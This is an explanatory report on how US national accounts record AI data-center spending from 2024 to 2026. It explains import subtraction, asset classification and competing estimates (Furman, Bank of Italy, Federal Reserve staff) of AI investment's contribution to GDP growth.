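# AI data-center investment in the US national accounts, 2024–2026, as a signal of growth

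## How AI spending enters GDP

Since 2024, companies in the United States have spent heavily on data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). AI capex (capital expenditure) is spending on data centers and their servers, chips, networking and power equipment. Much of it comes from the hyperscalers, the few companies that own very large data-center fleets, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's owner) and Meta. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, put the capital spending of large US technology companies at $245 billion in 2024 and more than $275 billion in the first three quarters of 2025. Spending on this scale can move gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a given period, and in 2025 some prominent economists credited it with most US economic growth.

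How well AI data-center investment signals growth depends partly on how the national accounts record it. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the accounts, sorts purchases by who buys them, whether they will last more than a year, and whether they come from abroad, not by whether they relate to AI.

### Why imports carry a minus sign

BEA's headline measure of GDP adds up what final buyers spend:

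GDP = C + I + G + X − M

C is consumption by households, I is investment, G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. A final buyer does not use up the purchase in making something else. A bakery's flour is an intermediate input, so its cost is counted in GDP as part of the price of the bread. The bakery's oven lasts for years, so it counts as investment. Private fixed investment, the part of I that matters most here, is private spending on buildings, equipment, software and research that will be used in production for more than a year. It was $5.2 trillion in 2024, out of a GDP of $29.3 trillion, according to BEA's *Updated Summary of NIPA Methodologies* (2025).

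The minus sign in front of M, which misleads many people, removes imports already counted elsewhere in the formula. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog (2018) gives the example of a household that buys an imported car for $30,000. The purchase adds $30,000 to C, because consumption covers everything households buy, wherever it comes from. Subtracting the same $30,000 as an import cancels this out, so GDP, which measures domestic production, doesn't change.

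Suppose a US dealer imports a server for $90, then delivers and installs it for a hyperscaler, charging $100 in total. Investment rises by $100, imports rise by $90, and consumption, government purchases and exports do not change, so GDP rises by $10. BEA can also reach this figure by measuring production or income, and *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) describes both methods alongside the spending approach. The production approach measures the dealer's value added, which is the $100 sale minus the $90 cost of the server. The income approach measures the $10 earned by the dealer's workers and owners. If the server is still in the dealer's warehouse when the quarter ends, the $90 is added to investment as a rise in inventories, and the import cancels it.

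The purchase therefore raised investment by $100, and its net-of-imports contribution, which is what remains after subtracting the related imports, was $10. Both figures are correct, and much of the disagreement about AI and growth comes down to which one an economist quotes. If the hyperscaler had not bought the server, GDP would have been $10 lower, so the subtraction doesn't mean that the import reduced GDP by $90.

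The $90 figure is invented but plausible. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the advanced chips, and much of the server assembly happens in Asia and Mexico. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports an estimate by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed that AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023.

The rule that an import is foreign production has one large exception. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, designs them largely in the United States and pays foreign companies to make them. *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), a report from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a hypothetical example. Nvidia pays a foreign contractor $10,000 to make a chip and sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000. The server maker then charges a US data-center owner $50,000. BEA adds $50,000 of investment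 and subtracts $50,000 of imports, so the purchase adds nothing to GDP, although $30,000 of the price is the return on American design. International guidelines would add that $30,000 back as an export. BEA doesn't, partly because its trade figures are based on customs documents, and the chips never cross the US border on their way to the server maker.

Nvidia's wages and profits appear when BEA adds up incomes instead of spending. The two totals match in principle, but comparing them does not reveal the gap because other errors, such as income hidden from the tax authorities, are larger. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's US operating profit as a stand-in for the missing value and concludes that published GDP growth has been about 0.3 percentage points too low over the past year. Although the stand-in is rough, the conclusion that growth was understated seems fairly safe, since BEA told Epoch AI that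 it lacks data on sales of this kind.

### Where each part of a data center goes

No single line in the accounts holds a whole data center. BEA splits the cost among several.

| What the company pays for | Where BEA records it |
|---|---|
| The building | Nonresidential structures |
| Servers, with the AI chips inside them | Information processing equipment: computers and peripheral equipment |
| Networking gear | Information processing equipment: other (or with the server, if it comes inside the rack) |
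| A power plant | Nonresidential structures: power and communication; its turbines and transformers are industrial equipment |
| Software, whether bought or written in-house | Intellectual property products: software |
| A training run | Intellectual property products: research and development, if the company books it that way |
| Land | Nowhere, because nobody produced it |

BEA relies on a Census Bureau construction survey to measure spending on the buildings. Until recently, BEA published no separate figure for data centers, which the Census Bureau classifies as a type of office. BEA (2025) announced that it would introduce one in its September 2025 annual update. The buildings are the easiest part of the spending to identify, but most of the money goes to the equipment inside them, which BEA reports in much broader categories.

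Software counts as investment even when no sale takes place. Highfill and colleagues imagine a telecommunications company that wants an AI program for customer service. If it pays an outside developer $100, BEA records $100 of investment in software. If its own staff do $50 of research and $50 of programming, BEA records $50 of investment in research and development (R&D) and $50 in software. GDP rises by $100 in both cases.

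A training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, gets similar treatment. When OpenAI trains a model on computers that it rents from Amazon, the rent is part of the cost of an R&D project. Carpinelli and colleagues count it as investment in intellectual property, provided the company records the expense as R&D. BEA's R&D figures come mainly from National Science Foundation surveys, so much depends on how companies fill in the forms. One server can therefore enter GDP twice, first as equipment when Amazon buys it and then gradually in the R&D that OpenAI does on it. Under the rules this isn't double counting, because BEA doesn't deduct wear on the machine when it calculates gross domestic product.

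The 2025 revision of the international accounting standard recommends treating the data that a company collects for its own use as a capital asset. *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.* (Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner, 2026) uses US estimates of these data assets, but the estimates are still experimental.

Once a data center is running, how its output is counted in GDP depends on the customer. A personal ChatGPT subscription is consumption. Cloud computing for the Department of Defense is a government purchase, and a foreign firm's use of a Google data center in the United States is an export. A carmaker's subscription is an intermediate input, so it is counted only as part of the value of the cars.

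The distinction between investment and intermediate input matters a great deal for chips. Among an AI vendor's needs, BEA (2026) lists servers and storage racks as capital but semiconductors as materials, which are used up in production like the bakery's flour. Goldman Sachs analysts have argued that this hides most of AI's effect. *AI's economic boost isn't showing up in GDP* reports their estimate that AI had raised US activity by about $160 billion since 2022, of which official statistics had captured only $45 billion. Their argument holds when a company imports a loose chip and installs it in its own machine, because the import is counted but the investment may not be. It is weaker when the chip arrives inside a finished server, because the server counts as investment and its price includes the chip.

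That assumes BEA counts the server as investment. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that some servers may be misclassified as intermediate inputs. In the example above, the $100 of investment would then go uncounted while the $90 of imports was still subtracted, so measured GDP would fall by $90 even though actual GDP had risen by $10.

### No line for AI

Highfill and Samuels (2026) state in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that the US accounts have no line item for AI. BEA does not treat AI as a type of asset, and none of its thousands of product categories is for AI alone. Every estimate of AI's share of investment or growth therefore starts from a proxy, an observable series that economists hope moves with AI.

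Estimates of AI investment can depend largely on which spending is used as a proxy. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) counts information processing equipment, software and data-center construction together, which made up one-third of all business investment in the third quarter of 2025. Data-center construction alone was about 1%. The one-third figure includes all office laptops and payroll software, while the 1% figure excludes the servers in data centers.

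*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve, reviews the main ways to measure AI investment. The hyperscalers' capex reports are timely, but they include land and non-AI spending and omit leased capacity. They also cover spending worldwide. Microsoft, for example, expected to spend only "more than half" of its roughly $80 billion for fiscal 2025 in the United States. BEA's figure for computers and peripheral equipment covers only US investment, but it combines AI servers with ordinary machines. One way to separate them is to extend the pre-2023 trend and count everything above it as AI. That works for a while, but the further the trend is extended, the more the gap includes changes unrelated to AI.

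BEA is developing better statistics on AI. Its director promised to publish experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of 2026, covering data-center construction, algorithm development and energy use (Arora 2026). In late November, BEA still listed them among its plans for the year. They may appear under another name, because an executive order of September 29 requires federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

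### Reading the growth figures

A few more terms come up whenever economists turn these entries into statements about growth.

Nominal values are measured in current prices, while real values adjust for price changes. According to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), nominal GDP grew at a 6.2% rate in that quarter and real GDP at 4.3%, with rising prices accounting for the difference. The price index used to convert nominal values to real ones is called a deflator. For computers, it must also account for changes in quality. If this year's $100 server does twice the work of last year's, and the deflator captures all of the improvement, the same spending counts as twice as much real investment.

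Both of those growth rates are annualized, so they show how much a series would grow in a full year if the quarter's pace continued. Real GDP rose by about 1.06% in the quarter, which compounds to 4.3% over four quarters. Annualizing makes the swings in volatile series look larger. Real investment in computers and peripheral equipment rose by about 19.5% in the first quarter of 2025, which is an annualized rate of 104%. For dollar amounts, BEA multiplies the quarterly figure by roughly four.

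A component's contribution to GDP growth, in percentage points, is roughly its share of GDP times its own growth rate. A component that makes up 2% of GDP and grows by 20% contributes 0.4 points. In the official series, FRED's *Contributions to Percent Change in Real Gross Domestic Product*, information processing equipment contributed 0.37 points in 2025 and 0.09 in 2024, before any subtraction for imports. These figures don't show what the economy would have done without the build-out, because the same workers and money might have gone into something else.

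People also confuse the level of GDP with its growth. AI spending contributes to growth only in years when it rises. Suppose that AI capex, all of it on American goods, goes from $100 billion in one year to $200 billion in the next. The increase adds $100 billion to GDP and raises the growth rate. If spending stays at $200 billion in the third year, it supports the same level of GDP but contributes nothing to growth. If it falls to $150 billion in the fourth, it reduces growth, even though it is still 50% higher than in the first year.

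Investment, finally, is a flow, the amount that companies add in a year. The capital stock is the value of all the productive assets in existence:

next year's stock = this year's stock − depreciation + investment

Investment can rise sharply while the capital stock grows only modestly, especially when equipment ages as fast as AI servers do. If companies own $1,000 worth of servers and $200 worth wears out or becomes obsolete each year, they must buy $200 worth a year to keep the stock level. If they raise their purchases by half, to $300, the stock grows to $1,100, a gain of only 10%.

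The economist William Nordhaus uses the term "economic singularity" for a point after which information technology makes economic growth accelerate sharply. His tests for whether that point is approaching are based on capital, including how fast the capital stock grows and how much of it consists of computers, software and similar assets. For the spending since 2024, the question is whether it has begun to change the capital stock in a way that could keep growth accelerating, or whether it is an ordinary investment boom, which raises GDP while the spending lasts.

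## What US firms bought and how the mix of investment changed

Government agencies survey what businesses buy and build in the United States, and technology companies report their own spending to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

### Official figures

Computers are the biggest item. In dollar terms, US business investment in computers and peripheral equipment was about the same in the second quarter of 2017 as in the third quarter of 2000, at annual rates of $104 billion and $106 billion (Bureau of Economic Analysis [BEA], *Private fixed investment*, 2026). It rose during the pandemic, slipped in 2023 and ended that year at $155 billion. It then reached $384 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $406 billion in the second. The second-quarter figure dates from July and may have changed since, because BEA (2026) scheduled an annual revision of the accounts for September 30.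 *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) gives BEA's first estimate of third-quarter growth in computer investment as an annualized 37.4%, or about 8% over the three months.

Companies spend less on the buildings, but that spending has lately grown even faster. Data-center construction ran at an annual rate of $24 billion in December 2023 and $59 billion in May 2026, according to Census Bureau figures in the Federal Reserve tables of Soto and colleagues. *Data center boom stays red-hot* (Peck, 2026) reports that the rate had reached $105.2 billion by October, nearly double the level of a year earlier.

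Some of the jump since May comes from revised data, not new construction. *Data centers kept nonresidential construction spending positive in September* (Obando, 2026) gives an annualized growth rate of 217% since May, or about 47% in four months. Counting back from October at that pace puts May spending at roughly $66 billion, so the Census Bureau has presumably raised its earlier figure for May.

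### What the companies report

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The total was $155 billion in 2022 and $150 billion in 2023, then rose to $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 come to $755 billion. Amazon alone expects to spend $200 billion that year, more than the five companies combined spent in 2023.

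Wachter and Wachter tentatively project $1,090 billion for 2027. This figure deserves less weight because no company has issued formal guidance for that year. They based it on contracts, lease commitments and revenue targets instead.

| Billions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and peripherals, US (BEA) | 149 | 179 | 271 | 406 (annual rate, second quarter) |
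| Data-center construction, US (Census Bureau) | 20 | 35 | 50 | 105 (annual rate, October) |
| Capex of five firms, worldwide (Wachter and Wachter) | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 (forecast) |

The two official rows total $321 billion for 2025, compared with $381 billion in capex from the companies. Much of the difference is money the companies spend abroad. The newsletter Understanding AI estimates that only 70 to 75% of big technology companies' capex goes to the United States, which would reduce the $381 billion to around $275 billion.

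The firms' fiscal years also differ, with Microsoft's ending in June and Oracle's in May. Wachter and Wachter therefore give Microsoft $65 billion for 2025, while the quarterly figures that Soto and colleagues collected add up to $83 billion for the calendar year. Spending is rising so fast that shifting the period by six months changes the total considerably. This timing difference probably helps explain why Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the same five firms above $400 billion in 2025. It also means that Microsoft's apparent jump to $175 billion in 2026 is partly an artifact, because that figure comes from analysts' compilations and not from the same line of its accounts.

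Leases are harder to count. Meta's total includes repayments on finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases on credit, while Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle report only cash spending on property and equipment. Many leases haven't started yet. Microsoft's commitments under such leases rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter.

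Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five firms' capex to exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time, and finds them turning to leases and joint ventures to cover the difference. If an investment fund builds a data center and leases it to Meta, the Census Bureau records the construction, but Meta's capex may not include it. As the firms lease more, their capex becomes a less complete measure of data-center construction.

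The official surveys also aim to cover all businesses, while Wachter and Wachter cover five companies. Wachter and Wachter estimate that xAI and four smaller companies that own data centers, including CoreWeave, spent another $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025. A hyperscaler that rents computing from CoreWeave books the payments as an operating expense, so its capex excludes them. AI developers own some of their computing capacity and get some from the hyperscalers, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026).

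Comparing increases instead of levels removes much of the non-AI spending in both records, such as office laptops and Amazon's warehouses. Between 2023 and 2025, the two official rows rose by about $150 billion. The companies' total rose by $231 billion, of which $162 billion to $173 billion was in the United States if the US share of the increase was 70 to 75%. The two records therefore show fairly similar increases in US spending, though their levels differ. An exact match would be a coincidence, because the official rows omit most networking and power equipment and the filings omit CoreWeave and its peers.

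### Share of the economy

Wachter and Wachter divide their five-firm total by US GDP and get 0.6% for 2022, 1.2% for 2025 and 2.4% for 2026. The total's share of private fixed investment rises from 3.3% to 7.1% and then 13.7% in the same years. As they point out, this compares worldwide spending with US totals. Counting only 70 to 75% of that spending would reduce the 2026 figures to about 1.7 or 1.8% of GDP and 10% of private fixed investment. Their GDP projection also looks low, because they assume 3% nominal growth a year and nominal GDP grew at more than twice that rate in both the second and third quarters of 2026.

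Epoch AI's method avoids the problem of geography by starting from US data. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz 2026) measures computer spending as a share of GDP and counts anything above the 2015–2022 trend as AI spending. It adds data-center construction and an estimate for networking equipment. The networking figure is an estimate because BEA's communications equipment category mixes data-center switches with ordinary telecom gear.

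The networking estimate starts from the sales and market share of Arista, a switch maker. These imply a world market for data-center Ethernet switches of about $36 billion a year in late 2025, and Juniewicz assigns 70% of that to the United States. She adds an estimate for Nvidia switches that use a different standard.

By this method, AI investment was about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Investment in all computing infrastructure was about 1.5%, up from an average of 0.7% in 2015–2022. The method understates AI investment if companies are buying fewer ordinary computers to pay for AI, because the trend is then too high, and overstates it if ordinary purchases have picked up. A large error is less likely because Epoch AI found that growth in the computer category since mid-2023 closely tracks both net imports of AI chips and Nvidia's sales to American customers.

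Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, gives a much larger estimate. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), he puts investment in data centers and the computers and communications equipment in them at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. Other private investment is 16.1% of GDP, so the build-out makes up about 13% of all private investment.

| Estimate | What it includes | Period | Share of GDP |
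|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and Wachter | Five firms' capex, worldwide | 2026 (forecast) | 2.4% |
| Juniewicz | Above-trend computers, data-center construction and data-center networking | First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% |
| Furman, full count | Data centers, computers and communications equipment | Late 2026 | 2.5% |
| Furman, above trend | The same categories, minus their 2015–2022 trend | Third quarter of 2026 | 1.3% |

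Furman's two figures imply that nearly half of his 2.5% is spending that the old trend would have produced anyway. Two differences largely explain why his 1.3% is still higher than Juniewicz's 0.8%. His figure is for two quarters later, in a period when construction alone was growing by at least 8% a month, and he includes all above-trend communications equipment. The above-trend figures are the right ones for judging how far the mix of investment has shifted. Wachter and Wachter's 2.4% is close to Furman's 2.5% mostly by luck, since one includes data centers abroad and the other includes office computers in the US.

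The share may keep rising. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the build-out will average about 3.6% of GDP a year over 2025–2032 if developers complete 183 gigawatts of data centers by 2032, at about $41 billion per gigawatt.

### The rest of investment

While AI spending rose, other private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, by Furman's count. In dollars, it still grew from roughly $4.9 trillion to $5.4 trillion, based on GDP of $29.3 trillion in 2024 and the nearly $34 trillion that Furman's figures imply today. Inflation accounts for a good part of that growth.

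McKinsey's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)* describes a change only in the mix of investment. Data-center investment tripled in the three years after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, but total productive investment stayed flat as a share of GDP. That description was fair for 2025 but now looks out of date, because AI spending has since risen by more than other investment has fallen. Furman finds business investment at its highest share of GDP since 1982.

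The rest of investment has shrunk in construction. After adjusting for building costs, Furman finds that nonresidential construction outside data centers and power fell by 13% over the past year. Factory construction fell by 22%, and office and warehouse construction fell by 13% each. Power construction, which includes oil and gas, rose by 6%, and some of that probably serves data centers. The declines were large enough to pull down total construction spending, which includes housing and public works. In September 2026 it was 2.7% lower than a year earlier, according to the Census Bureau. Housing investment fell at an annualized rate of 3.3% in the third quarter.

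### Did AI push the rest out?

Rainey writes that data centers "squeezed out home building", but the GDP release behind the article shows only that data-center investment rose while home building fell. Such a squeeze is plausible because data centers compete with other projects for electricians, materials and loans. The Associated General Contractors of America's *Construction Spending Climbs in August From July but Trails Year-ago Level* (2026) lists scarce labor and rising materials and interest costs among the threats to further growth. Furman emphasizes interest rates. The economy was already at full employment and inflation was above target when the boom added to demand, so the Federal Reserve has reason to keep rates higher, and housing is especially sensitive to them.

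The timing makes this explanation less likely for offices. In Peck's data, office construction peaked at an annual rate of $73 billion in February 2020, just before the pandemic and nearly three years before ChatGPT, and had fallen to $46 billion by October 2026. Remote work is a more obvious cause than AI. Factory construction had also boomed after Congress passed subsidies for chip and clean-energy plants in 2022, and some decline was likely once builders finished those projects.

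EconoTimes' *U.S. Data Center Construction Rises 73.2% as Other Private Construction Falls* (2026) reports that other private construction fell by about $88 billion, at an annual rate, in the year to August. Data-center construction rose by only about $36 billion over the same period. Competition for builders therefore can't explain the whole decline unless each dollar of data-center construction displaced more than two dollars of other construction. Servers account for far more AI spending than buildings do, but they require few construction workers.

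Contractors' backlog of unfinished work shrank in October, which also suggests a shortage of customers rather than workers. If data centers were hiring away all the electricians, other customers would have to wait and the backlog would grow. Obando (2026), in *Construction backlog growth streak snapped in October*, quotes a trade-association economist who blamed the decline on "worsening prospects for the 88% of contractors" without data-center contracts. Associated General Contractors of America's *Construction Spending Declines In July From June And A Year Earlier* (2026) likewise describes soft demand for most types of projects.

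AI spending may have contributed to weak demand, because high interest rates drive customers away and AI is one of several reasons rates were high. Consumer prices rose at an annualized 5.3% in the second quarter of 2026, and at 3.6% without food and energy, so the Federal Reserve had reason to keep rates high apart from any inflation data centers added. AI spending probably held back some home building through interest rates, but it probably had little to do with the decline in offices.

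National totals can't show how much data centers displaced other investment, because AI, energy prices, interest rates and the end of the factory boom all affected them. Local data would be more informative. If data centers are taking workers from other projects, construction wages should have risen faster, and other building fallen further, in places such as northern Virginia than in similar places without data centers. This comparison would still miss the effect of interest rates, because they rise for the whole country.

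## How much of GDP growth the spending accounts for

Estimates of how much US growth came from AI spending in 2025 range from nearly all of it to almost none. They are based on the same official data and much the same formula. They differ mainly in how they treat imports and, to a lesser extent, in which kinds of spending they count.

### The contribution formula

For a single quarter, the contribution of one kind of spending is approximately

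contribution = share of GDP in the previous quarter × real growth over the quarter × 4

Multiplying by four puts the result at an annual rate, to match the way BEA reports GDP growth.

Business investment in computers and peripheral equipment rose 18.1% in the first quarter of 2026, from an annual rate of $325 billion to $384 billion. GDP was about $31.5 trillion, so this investment was 1.03% of GDP before the increase. Multiplying 1.03% by 18.1% gives a contribution to GDP growth of 0.19 percentage points for the quarter, or about 0.75 points at an annual rate.

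Soto and colleagues get 0.59 points for the same item. They use real growth, as the formula requires, while the dollar figures above include price changes, so rising prices explain at least part of the gap. To explain all of it, computer prices would have had to rise by about 3% that quarter, which is believable given that the export price of Korean memory chips rose by 11% in the same quarter.

Soto and colleagues annualize the contribution of computers by multiplying their quarterly growth rate by four and adding a small correction for compounding in GDP as a whole. In this quarter, the correction is less than a thousandth of a point. They don't use the compounded growth rates that BEA and newspapers usually quote, because contributions have to add up to GDP growth, and GDP grows so slowly that compounding barely affects it. Computers' growth of 18.1% a quarter compounds to 94% a year,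 and multiplying that by their 1.03% share of GDP gives a contribution of 0.97 points, which is much too high.

The contribution to GDP growth depends on how much spending increases, so it can fall even while spending rises. In the second quarter of 2026, spending on computers rose by only 5.7%, and its contribution fell from 0.75 to about 0.27 percentage points, before any adjustment for prices.

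### The 92% claim

In the best-known estimate, posted on X on September 27, 2025, Furman calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software, only 4% of GDP, accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of that year. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1% without those categories. The title is a little misleading, since the two categories exclude data-center buildings and include much that is unrelated to AI.

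Furman's 92% is so high partly because growth was so low. According to the figures available that September, GDP had shrunk at a 0.6% rate in the first quarter and grown at a 3.8% rate in the second, which averages about 1.6%. His 92% of that is about 1.5 percentage points. If the rest of the economy had done better and GDP had grown at 3%, the same 1.5 points would have been half of growth. A percentage for the first quarter alone would be meaningless, because equipment and software contributed a large positive amount to a negative total.

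Shares of growth can also add up to more than 100% when some components of GDP shrink. Consumer spending contributed 0.4 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 1.7 in the second, according to Carpinelli and colleagues. That averages about two-thirds of growth, on top of Furman's 92%, while other components, including housing and commercial building, were shrinking. Furman's figure therefore means that increases and decreases elsewhere nearly canceled out, not that everything else together supplied only 8% of the new demand.

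Even before any adjustment for imports, 92% looks high. Evercore ISI, an investment research firm, attributed 70% of growth in the same half-year to the AI investment boom. J.P. Morgan estimated 1.1 points, also about 70% of growth. The tables of Carpinelli and colleagues imply a similar contribution. Equipment and software added 7.6 points to the growth of private fixed investment in the first quarter and 4.5 in the second. Private fixed investment is a little under 18% of GDP, so these convert to 1.3 and 0.8 points of GDP growth, an average of just under 1.1. Differences in data or method presumably explain the rest of the gap with Furman's figure, which is at the top of the range.

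Lichtenberg quotes Furman as reasoning that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, so other sectors would have grown more. "In very rough terms," Furman wrote, this extra growth might have made up for about half of what the boom added. On that guess, growth without the boom would have been around 0.8 or 0.9%, rather than 0.1%. Economists can test such guesses only by simulating an economy without the build-out, which the contribution formula does not do.

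*Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells 2026), a Richmond Fed magazine article, repeats the 92% figure without mentioning imports or what other sectors might have done instead. It also describes AI investment as a larger contributor to "overall economic activity" than consumer spending, which confuses growth with the level of GDP. Consumer spending is around 70% of the economy, so AI investment could exceed it only as a source of growth, and only over a short period.

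The St. Louis Fed's estimate, from Patro and Rubinton's *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (2026), adds research and development and data-center construction to equipment and software. They conclude that together the four categories contributed significantly to real growth in the first nine months of 2025. Including R&D makes sense because it covers AI companies' training runs, but it also covers drug trials and car design. Construction affects the total much less. According to Federal Reserve staff figures, data-center buildings added no more than 0.05 percentage points to growth in any quarter of 2025.

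### Subtracting imports

Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy count the same equipment and software as Furman but subtract imports of technology goods. This cuts the contribution to GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025 from more than 1 percentage point to about 0.3. The net contributions in the second and third quarters are 0.6 and 0.2. The first-quarter figure changes most because imports of computers and peripherals grew at an annualized rate of 236%, more than twice as fast as investment in them.

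They estimate that the net contribution averaged around 20% of growth over the nine months. Their rounded figures give a share closer to 15%, since the contributions total 1.1 points and the three quarterly growth rates total 7.5. Either share is large for a category that makes up 4% of GDP, which would have supplied 4% of growth if it had grown at the same rate as the rest of the economy.

The Federal Reserve staff estimate, by Soto and colleagues, uses different categories. It includes software, data-center buildings, power facilities and computers, with an adjustment for trade in computers and their parts. The components add up as follows, in percentage points.

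| Quarter | Software | Data centers and power | Computers | Net trade in computers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q1 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.49 | −0.49 | 0.50 |
| 2025 Q2 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.38 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| 2025 Q3 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.42 |
| 2025 Q4 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.57 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| 2026 Q1 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.59 | −0.45 | 0.73 |

AI data-center investment's contribution to GDP growth averaged 0.52 percentage points in 2025, about a quarter of growth as BEA then measured it. In the first quarter of 2026, it contributed 0.73 points of the 2.1% growth, or just over a third.

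These sums are higher than the Bank of Italy figures for every quarter that both cover, partly because Soto and colleagues leave out networking gear and other information processing equipment, which Carpinelli and colleagues include. Investment in that category fell in the second and third quarters of 2025, taking roughly 0.2 points off GDP growth in each quarter. That accounts for most of the gap in the third quarter and less than half of it in the second. The sums are also higher because Soto and colleagues subtract only part of the trade in computers.

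Nearly three-fifths of the Federal Reserve staff's 2025 total comes from software, the component with the weakest link to data centers. Without software, the average quarterly contribution falls from 0.52 percentage points to 0.21. Some of that software is AI, and some of the rest exists because of AI, but companies were already spending heavily on software before ChatGPT. In 2022, the same components contributed an average of 0.34 points a quarter, almost all of it from software. The average fell to 0.27 in 2023 and 0.18 in 2024.

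The 2025 contribution of 0.52 points is only about 0.25 points above the 2022–2024 average, and that difference is a better guide to what the AI boom added than the full amount. Excluding software gives a similar result, because the other components contributed almost nothing in 2022 and 0.21 points in 2025. Neither method is exact. For instance, software spending might have slowed further without AI, in which case some of the contribution treated as ordinary is also due to AI.

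Goldman Sachs's economists come closest to a net effect of zero. Carpinelli and colleagues cite a March 2025 Goldman note titled "Why AI Spending Is Not Boosting GDP." Goldman later estimated that official statistics had captured only $45 billion of AI's effect since 2022, which is about 0.15% of GDP, or around 0.05 percentage points a year over roughly three years. But it put AI's actual effect more than three times as high.

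The claim that AI hardware added nothing to GDP growth is easier to defend than the same claim about everything in the Federal Reserve staff's total. In the first and fourth quarters of 2025, trade in computers offset the entire contribution of investment in them. Axios reports that the boost at the end of that year fell from 0.75 percentage points to 0.14 after accounting for imports. Over the full year, hardware still made some contribution, and software added much more.

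| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Imports | Points of growth | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | Information processing equipment, software | Not subtracted | 1.5 | 92% |
| Evercore ISI | First half of 2025 | AI-driven investment | Not subtracted | 1.1 | 70% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | Information processing equipment, software | Technology imports subtracted | 0.4 (average) | 15–20% |
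| Soto and colleagues | All of 2025 | Computers, software, data centers, power | Part of net computer imports subtracted | 0.5 (average) | 26% |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Computers, software, data centers, power | Part of net computer imports subtracted | 0.7 | 35% |

The shares use the GDP figures available at the time, and the percentage-point figures for Furman and Evercore are calculated from their percentages. Most of the gap between the top and bottom of the table comes from the import adjustment, which is much rougher than the decimals suggest.

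### How good is the import adjustment?

The Bank of Italy and Federal Reserve staff estimates both leave out inventories, which distorts AI's contribution when equipment is imported in one quarter and installed in the next. Early in 2025, importers hurried to bring goods into the country before President Trump's new tariffs. A server that arrived in March and went into a data center in May counts as an import in the first quarter and as fixed investment in the second. BEA's total is still right, because the server adds to inventories in the meantime. Without inventories, the two estimates make AI's contribution too low in the first quarter and too high in the second.

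The Federal Reserve staff figures closely fit this pattern. Trade in computers took 0.49 points off growth in the first quarter of 2025 and almost nothing in the second, although companies kept buying. The half-year average of about 0.75 points is more trustworthy than either quarter's figure (0.50 and 1.01). Averaging also smooths the later swing from 0.14 to 0.73 points, giving 0.44 for the two quarters. Tariffs are a less likely cause of that swing because the administration had exempted many AI inputs, but large shipments can bunch together for other reasons.

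How much of the imports to subtract is also uncertain. BEA does not divide imported computers between those that businesses install and those that households take home. Soto and colleagues therefore scale down the trade figures using a ratio from imports in general:

weight = capital goods ÷ (capital goods + consumer goods)

They apply a similar ratio to exports. Computers differ from other imports, however, because most of the recent growth in computer imports has come from servers, which few households own. This makes the weight too low, so the estimate leaves some foreign production in AI's contribution.

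The effect could be substantial. If the weight was 0.6 throughout 2025, the year's subtraction for trade in computers would have totaled nearly 1.9 points without it, instead of 1.1. That is slightly more than the 1.8 points that investment in computers contributed, so the net contribution of computers would have been about zero, and Goldman's conclusion would hold for hardware. But the full subtraction would be too large, because some imported computers go to households. Hardware's net contribution therefore probably lies between zero and the published figure.

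The same estimate does not subtract other imported equipment. Computer hardware was only about half of AI-related imports in 2025, according to Minneapolis Fed research described by Axios. The rest included cooling systems, electrical equipment and networking gear. Omitting imported network switches causes no error, because Soto and colleagues also leave out spending on them. But the construction and power figures may include a data center's foreign transformers and cooling equipment as if they were made in the US. Those two components are small, so the error is probably small too.

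The price of an imported server includes profit that Nvidia earns in the United States from designing chips, which is one reason Carpinelli and colleagues give for why their figures may be too low. Epoch AI's estimate that measured GDP growth has been about 0.3 points too low over the past year gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Adding all of it to the Federal Reserve staff figure for early 2026 would raise AI's contribution from 0.73 points to about 1. That is more an upper limit than a correction, because Nvidia also earns profits on chips that never enter the United States.

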